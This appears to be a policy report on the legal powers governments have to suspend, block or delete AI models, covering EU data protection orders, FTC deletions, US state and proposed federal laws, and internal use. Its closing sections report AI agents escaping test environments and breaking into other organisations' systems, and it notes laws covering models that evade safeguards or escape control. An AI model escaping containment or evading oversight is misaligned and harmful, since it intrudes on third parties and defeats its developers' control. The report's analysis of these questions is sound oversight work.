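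Downloaded image generators are even harder for regulators to control. The EU ban covers AI systems, so it may not cover model weights alone, and the AI Act's duties for "deployers" do not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses a home computer to turn a neighbour's photograph into a fake nude may be committing a crime under national law, but there is no online service for a regulator to block.

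The technical means to block a hosted chatbot already exist and work within a day, whatever the reason for the block. Indonesia could block a chatbot with dangerous hacking abilities as easily as it blocked Grok. But in Britain, Ofcom would first have to persuade a court that the company was breaching a duty in the Online Safety Act, and the Act contains no duty to limit a model's capabilities.

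## Suspension and deletion orders under data protection and consumer law

Data protection authorities in Europe can forbid a company to use personal data, which a public chatbot needs to run. Italy's authority used this power to take ChatGPT offline there in March 2023. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies delete AI models built with improperly obtained data.

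### The power to ban processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using and deleting information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. It must also tell people what it does with their data, and keep the data accurate and secure.

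If a company breaches the GDPR, Article 58(2) lets the national authority order it to change its practices or erase data. The authority can also impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot provider processes personal data whenever someone logs in or types a question, so a ban on processing the data of people in Italy means it cannot lawfully serve them. The provider has usually also trained its model on web pages that mention people by name, and the model may repeat or invent details about them. The data protection authority can act on any of this without examining what else the model can do.

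### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. News reports about the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to its later decision in the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president, acting alone, signed an emergency order, which the board ratified nine days later.

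The Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) gives these grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or the people whose data it had collected for training, how it used their data.
- It had no appropriate legal basis for training on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

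The order provisionally banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Disobeying it could have led to a fine and, under Italian law, three months to two years in prison. OpenAI blocked Italian users. Altman, its chief executive, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI met the first seven. OpenAI had until 30 April to explain its training publicly, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users their age. It also had to correct false statements about people or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their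 conversations.

The other two conditions, which had later deadlines, were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet. ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

The ban led OpenAI to start talks with the Garante within a week. Most of the resulting changes were to notices, forms and settings. The Garante did not require OpenAI to retrain the model or limit its abilities, and the new age check relied on users to enter their own age.

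### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign about its use of data. The main finding, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach and had not run an earlier campaign that the regulator had ordered in April 2023.

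A court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is established when its data use crosses borders. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

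The Garante had argued that it kept jurisdiction over infringements that ended before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It also objected that the distinction would require an authority to decide what kind of infringement had occurred before it knew whether it could hear the case.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap in which a company could launch a product from abroad, break the rules, and open a European subsidiary before any regulator finished its case. PPC Land (2026) notes that OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, though the court made no finding about its motives. The Irish authority can still pursue the same infringements, so the gap depends partly on how quickly it acts.

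The court did not question the 2023 suspension. It mentioned Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures in its own territory for up to three months. Italy could therefore probably suspend ChatGPT again in an emergency, but would normally have to leave the lasting decision to Ireland.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek had no European establishment, so it could not rely on the GDPR's one-stop shop. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR.

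On 30 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's website still worked there. DeepSeek had also failed to explain its legal basis for using data, appoint an EU representative or protect the data it stored in China. The order calls the ban "definitive" but also an urgent measure pending the full investigation.

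DeepSeek only partly complied with the Italian privacy regulator's order. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the app stayed out of the app stores, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it and the web version stayed online. OpenAI had switched off its own service in Italy in 2023. When a company doesn't do so, regulators need help from app stores and internet providers to enforce a processing ban.

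South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission instead recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while it fixed its practices. DeepSeek agreed, and app stores stopped offering downloads at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

In April the Korean regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad, including the text of their prompts. Its recommendations included deleting the prompts transferred to Volcano, ByteDance's cloud business. They would have the force of a correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April after DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Digital Policy Alert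 lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

| Case | Form of action | What stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Emergency order | The whole service | Back after about four weeks, with conditions |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Emergency order | App downloads | Website stayed reachable |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Recommendation that DeepSeek accepted | New downloads | Back after about ten weeks |

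In April 2026 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, closed consumer-law cases against DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and a chatbot called Nova AI without finding an infringement. The AGCM said the companies had made binding commitments to warn users about hallucinations, including permanent notices in Italian below the chat window. DeepSeek's promise to put Italian warnings on its website suggests that Italians could still use the service 15 months after the ban.

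### Grok's training data

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises X, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X kept Grok online but agreed within days to suspend its use of posts from the previous three months, and it made that commitment permanent in September.

The Irish authority opened an inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and a second inquiry in February 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images. Neither is known to have led to the chatbot's suspension.

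X's promise left open what should happen to a model already trained on unlawfully used data. On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

### When a regulator can order a model erased

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that an authority can order a company to erase a model. The authority must first find an infringement, and the remedy must be necessary and proportionate. The options include a fine, a temporary limit on processing, and erasure of the unlawfully used part of the training data. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

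Erasing a record from the training data does not remove what the model learned from it, because training spreads the effect of each record across many weights. Retraining without the record would solve this. Under the opinion, a company can offer to retrain the model, and the authority may consider this when deciding whether erasure would be excessive. The authority may also consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of personal data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible.

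These factors make erasure more likely for a small, specialised model than for a frontier model. Suppose a hospital supplier trains a diagnostic model entirely on patient records it had no right to use. Replacing the model might cost €100,000. If a frontier developer misused the same records, they might make up one-millionth of its training data, and retraining could cost hundreds of millions of euros. An authority would probably accept an output filter and a fine from the developer instead.

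What happens to a model already in use depends partly on whether it is anonymous. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data from it or obtaining such data through ordinary questions.

| Situation | Effect of unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that retains personal data | Later use may also be unlawful, depending on the case |
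| Another company runs such a model | The authority considers whether that company checked how the developer had trained it |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not cover the model's operation, so later use is unaffected |

The second situation matters for open-weight models because a European business that downloads one cannot assume that only the developer is responsible, especially if a court or regulator has already found the training unlawful.

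The opinion is guidance, not an order. No European authority is known to have ordered a developer to erase a frontier model.

### Algorithm deletion in the United States

American regulators have more experience with deletion. The FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, along with rules on children's privacy. Since 2019 it has repeatedly required companies to destroy improperly obtained data and the algorithms developed with it, so that they cannot keep the benefit.

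Everalbum, a photo storage company, is the clearest example. It turned on face recognition automatically for most users of its app, Ever, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. According to the JOLT Digest, it used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses under another name. A 2021 settlement announced by the FTC required the company to delete the closed accounts' photos and the models it had built from users' photos.

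| Company | What it had to destroy | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Facebook users' data and any algorithms derived from it | Deception: its app falsely said it would not collect identifying information |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos from closed accounts, and models built with users' photos | Deception about face recognition and deletion |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Children's data and algorithms built with it | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent |
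| Ring (2023) | Data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had improperly reviewed | Unfair and deceptive use of customers' private videos |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Shoppers' images and algorithms built with them | Unfairness: face recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves |

Rite Aid's case differs from the rest because the FTC objected mainly to how the pharmacy chain's face recognition system affected people. Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent false matches, and staff had followed or accused innocent customers. The FTC also banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years.

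These cases are the only established practice of ordering companies to delete AI models, but they are weak precedents for a frontier model. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the other companies settled, so no court had to decide the limits of the FTC's power. The models were also specialised and depended heavily on the improper data. A developer whose frontier model was trained on a small amount of misused chat data would have far more reason to contest an order, and could argue that deleting the whole model would be disproportionate to the violation.

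### The FTC's narrower use of its powers since 2025

Recent FTC action on AI services has mostly concerned advertising and children. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. That September the FTC demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about how their companion chatbots affect children. Since April 2026, companies have also had to comply with revised children's privacy rules, which require separate parental consent before they give children's data to others to train AI.

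In December 2025 the FTC also set aside an earlier AI order. The 2024 order had banned Rytr, a writing tool, from offering a feature that customers could use to produce fake reviews. The FTC said that the original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. By early December 2026 the FTC had apparently not ordered the suspension or deletion of a frontier model.

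The Rytr decision matters because unfairness is the FTC's most plausible ground for acting against a dangerous model. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A model that helped criminals attack hospitals might meet this test. But the commission was unwilling to hold Rytr responsible for fake reviews that its customers might write, so the same commission is unlikely to hold a developer responsible for a cyberattack that its customers might carry out.

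### Lawful data and dangerous abilities

If a developer trains a model on properly licensed text and handles every privacy request correctly, data protection law gives regulators no clear grounds to block the model, even if it can help someone design a pathogen. The FTC could act if the developer had lied about its safety tests, but a developer that disclosed the danger would not be deceiving anyone.

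Nearly every frontier developer trains on web pages containing personal data, so a regulator worried about a dangerous model might find a privacy infringement to act on. An order could interrupt the service temporarily, as Italy's first order against ChatGPT did. The developer could then correct the infringement and offer the same model again, or ask a court to annul an order whose real purpose had nothing to do with privacy. A dangerous ability could also lead to an infringement later. For example, if a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's network and copied patient records, the regulator could investigate the developer for unlawful processing.

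Unlike most product laws, the GDPR covers training and internal use as well as release. An authority could order a developer in Paris to stop training on unlawfully collected data before the model had any customers. It would find it harder to stop a developer in California that had not yet offered the model in Europe, since the GDPR applies to foreign companies mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

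Deletion orders are least effective against published weights. A company that erases personal data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as it usually would if the public could download the weights. Authorities could pursue individual businesses that run their own copies, but the GDPR does not apply to someone using a copy for purely personal purposes.

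## State and national AI laws: reporting duties and limited stopping powers

A law written for AI can address a model's dangerous abilities directly, even when there is no privacy breach or foreign customer. Outside China and the EU, however, the AI laws now in force mostly require developers to publish and report information. South Korea's science minister can order a company to stop breaking the country's AI law. The AI laws of California, New York and Japan do not let any official forbid a release, and the UK has no AI law.

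### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

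A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.

Under California's SB 53, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The public cannot obtain the reports, but state officials may pass them to the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A report could therefore reach the US Commerce Department,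 which has export control powers that California lacks.

The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer can be fined for breaking the framework it wrote, but if the framework rules out a release, the developer can change it before releasing the model and publish its reasons within 30 days.

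In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Even if the attorney general had agreed with the accusation, SB 53 would have provided for a fine but not for the model's withdrawal.

### The release ban that New York dropped

Lawmakers in California and New York have voted to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but neither ban became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's ban was in the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025.

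Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed changes that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as a complete rewrite. She signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. It also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

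Either ban would have given an attorney general grounds to ask a court to stop a dangerous release, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. But "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a company to apply before anyone has used its model. It would have been especially hard to apply to open weights, since the developer cannot predict how others will modify them.

From 1 January 2027, developers covered by the RAISE Act will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The act differs from SB 53 mainly in its deadlines, its penalties and the office that receives the reports.

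| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |
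| Power to forbid a release | None | None |

### What a state court could order

Both laws require a transparency report for each new model, but neither imposes a waiting period. In New York, a developer can publish the report "before or at the time of" deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The report covers matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

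A court might still delay a release under more general laws. California's attorney general can seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against unlawful business practices, and New York's has a similar power against persistent illegality. If a developer refused to publish a transparency report, a judge could perhaps order it not to release the model until it published one. Once the developer published an honest report, it could release the model the same day, even if the model was dangerous.

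Some states want to go further. In September 2026, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

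### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have apparently not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could be a target. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

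Congress considered another override in 2026. The draft Great American AI Act could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. A Senate draft reported in September also included an override of state laws, along with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

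Replacing state laws with a single national rule would save developers from filing similar reports in several states, and the federal government has more of the expertise needed to judge threats such as biological weapons. But if Congress overrode the state laws before a federal regulator was ready, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime.

### Suspension orders in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a confirmed violation, a power that American state officials lack. If the minister finds or suspects certain violations, officials can demand documents and inspect the company's premises.

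The Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of their most capable AI systems, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. This duty applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other criteria set by decree. The Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users, but not AI used only for national defence or security.

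The minister can order a company to stop a violation, which is different from stopping a model because it is dangerous. If a company offered a chatbot without assessing its risks, the ministry could argue that the violation continued for as long as the chatbot stayed online. If the company had done the assessment, the ministry would have to show that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The Act does not require approval before release, so the ministry might not start an investigation until the model was already in use.

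A company that ignores an order also faces only a small fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large foreign developer could easily afford to pay, but it might still obey to protect its reputation and its relations with the Korean government.

### Guidance in Japan and voluntary tests in the UK

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act has no penalties or other means of enforcing that duty, so officials who wanted to compel a company to act would have to rely on other laws. In January 2026, when other governments were blocking Grok over sexualised images, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards.

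The UK has no general AI statute. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had apparently not introduced such a bill by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. It has considerable technical expertise but cannot require developers to provide a model or delay its release.

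### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly asked companies to obtain something close to a licence. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory came after Google's Gemini chatbot angered officials with its answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

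The advisory did not specify how to apply for permission, what tests a model had to pass or how soon officials would decide. After startups and investors objected, the minister responsible said it was aimed at large platforms, not startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label unreliable models instead.

The advisory's legal basis was doubtful from the start. The ministry relied on rules about the care that online platforms must take over unlawful content, and those rules do not mention approval of AI models. A platform that ignored the advisory might still have worried about losing its protection from liability for users' posts. In guidelines published in November 2025, the government said India did not need a separate AI law for now.

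### Powers proposed in the US Congress

Several bills in Congress would create the stopping powers that the state laws lack. None of them is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Order available |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
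| AI Kill Switch Act | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security Secretary, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Slow down or shut down the system |
| MONITOR Act | A plan to release an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | An unacceptably dangerous model | Commerce Secretary | Block the release, or halt a model in an emergency |

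Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow or stop them. Without that ability, a developer could not reliably carry out a shutdown order.

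Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model is released, whereas the review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal use or release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the proposals, partly because the government could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The government could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin after 18 months. States could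 still adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a stopping power in unusual detail. The power would apply only to a present or impending risk that threatens harm on the same scale as SB 53's catastrophic risks. The risk would also have to involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

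The Commerce Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, the timetable could run as follows:

- By 11 March, the developer could ask for a hearing, in which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence.
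- By 10 April, the Secretary would have to decide the case.
- By 15 April, the provisional order would lapse unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one.
- A final order issued on 14 April would last until 13 July, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered the evidence. The bill addresses this by making orders expire, whereas the June 2026 export control order against Anthropic had no end date. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

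The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Agencies could no longer use emergency or export control laws for that purpose. They might still use those laws for other purposes, such as keeping models from foreign military intelligence agencies, which was the reason Lutnick gave for the June order.

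An emergency power works only if the Secretary learns of the danger in time. Under the July text, the largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed assessors, who would report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it. But developers would not need approval to release a model, so they could publish its weights before the assessors had finished. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would prevent this, but it would also delay harmless models.

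The July text would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Her version would keep a power to block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the new version.

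Progress in Congress has been slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

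## Models used only in-house and weights already public

Most powers to stop a model apply once a company sells it, exports it or offers it to the public. A developer that uses a new model only in-house may do none of these things. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to the developer does not affect copies other people hold.

Developers can use a model in-house for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, according to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The commentary also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

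Some existing laws apply while a model is used only in-house. The June 2026 export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, European data protection law covers training on personal data, and California's SB 53 makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But none of these clearly lets an official halt all internal use because a model is dangerous.

### Agents that escaped during testing

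In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission must now decide whether the AI Act applied to the models during those tests.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute, first reported by Euronews, over whether the EU AI Act applies to models still being tested. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

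The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but nothing in the Act treats an escape as a release. When OpenAI accidentally let an agent break into Hugging Face, it did not commercially supply anything to the company.

The Commission may have a simpler argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July involved both Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). OpenAI had begun launching GPT-5.6 in late June. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, OpenAI could not rely on an exemption for testing before release. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

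### Whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model

The Act's provisions on unreleased models support different conclusions. Some are in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

| Provision | Content | Whose case it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service | Developers |
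| Article 3(63) and recital 97 | Exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Developers |
| Article 52 | Requires notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold | Commission |
| Article 55 | Requires providers to reduce risks from a model's development as well as its release and use | Commission |
| Code of Practice | Commits companies that sign it to managing risk throughout a model's life | Commission |

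On a literal reading of Article 3(63), an unreleased research model is not a general-purpose AI model, so its developer has no duties. But PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the duty to notify can apply as early as the planning stage, because developers allocate computing power in advance and can predict whether they will cross the threshold. That duty would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after their release.

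Developers can argue that they must notify the European Commission only of models they intend to release. The Commission's *General FAQ* supports this reading, since it describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that never planned to release a model might therefore not have to notify the Commission of it.

The duty to manage risk raises the same problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run and the duties continue through all later phases, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). One way to reconcile this with the exemptions is to apply the duties to the whole life of any model that eventually reaches the market. Once a company released a model, the Commission could then penalise the company for careless testing before the release, but it might be unable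 to intervene during the tests. A model that stayed in-house would never come under the duties.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, under which they should "only proceed with the development" or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also report how they have used a model, including in developing other models. The code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models it excludes. But a company that uses the code to demonstrate compliance would find it awkward to argue that its commitments on development did not apply before release.

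Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test came under this exception when the agent reached other organisations' systems. This argument looks weak, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside a laboratory, and neither company planned the break-ins.

### Models that employees use for work

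The Commission has a better case when employees use an unreleased model for their everyday work. Pistillo's main argument has three steps:

- The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union".
- To be useful at work, a model usually has to be part of a system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files.
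- Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

If OpenAI gave a coding agent to its staff in Dublin, the Act might therefore cover the underlying model even if no customer ever used it.

The same recital also helps developers by exempting "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that screened European job applicants would fall outside this exemption. An agent that writes software for the developer's next model is harder to classify. The developer could argue that its engineers would manage without the agent, while the Commission could point to how much of the work the agent does.

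A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems made solely for scientific research. To decide what counts as scientific, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research to develop a product. A model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception would probably qualify, but one that helps the company train its next commercial product probably would not. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an imperfect guide, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

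All these arguments require some connection with the EU. Pistillo suggests that sending an agent's research results from the United States to staff in Europe might be enough. A company could avoid such a connection by keeping both the model and its results in California.

Even if the Act applied, withdrawal and recall would be poor remedies for a model that nobody outside the company uses. The Commission could do more by evaluating the model and then requesting safeguards, such as better isolation during tests.

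### What the Commission has asked for and decided

In October, the Commission asked for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. In requests reported in September, it had asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by other AI systems. It had also asked what developers did with outside evaluators' safety recommendations, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports.

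The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records that its independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October on losses of control over models. According to Bot Mutiny, they warned that leading developers had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies*. These channels may be especially useful when models are used only in-house, because outsiders cannot see that use.

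People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. By 6 December, however, the Commission had neither found that either company broke the Act nor ordered either to change how it used its models internally. The EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide whether the Act applies.

### Computer misuse law and injunctions

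Laws against hacking protect the computer that someone breaks into, so they apply whether or not the model is on the market. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company or its staff intended the unauthorised access. A company that expected its agent to stay inside a test environment did not intend a break-in. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar intent requirement.

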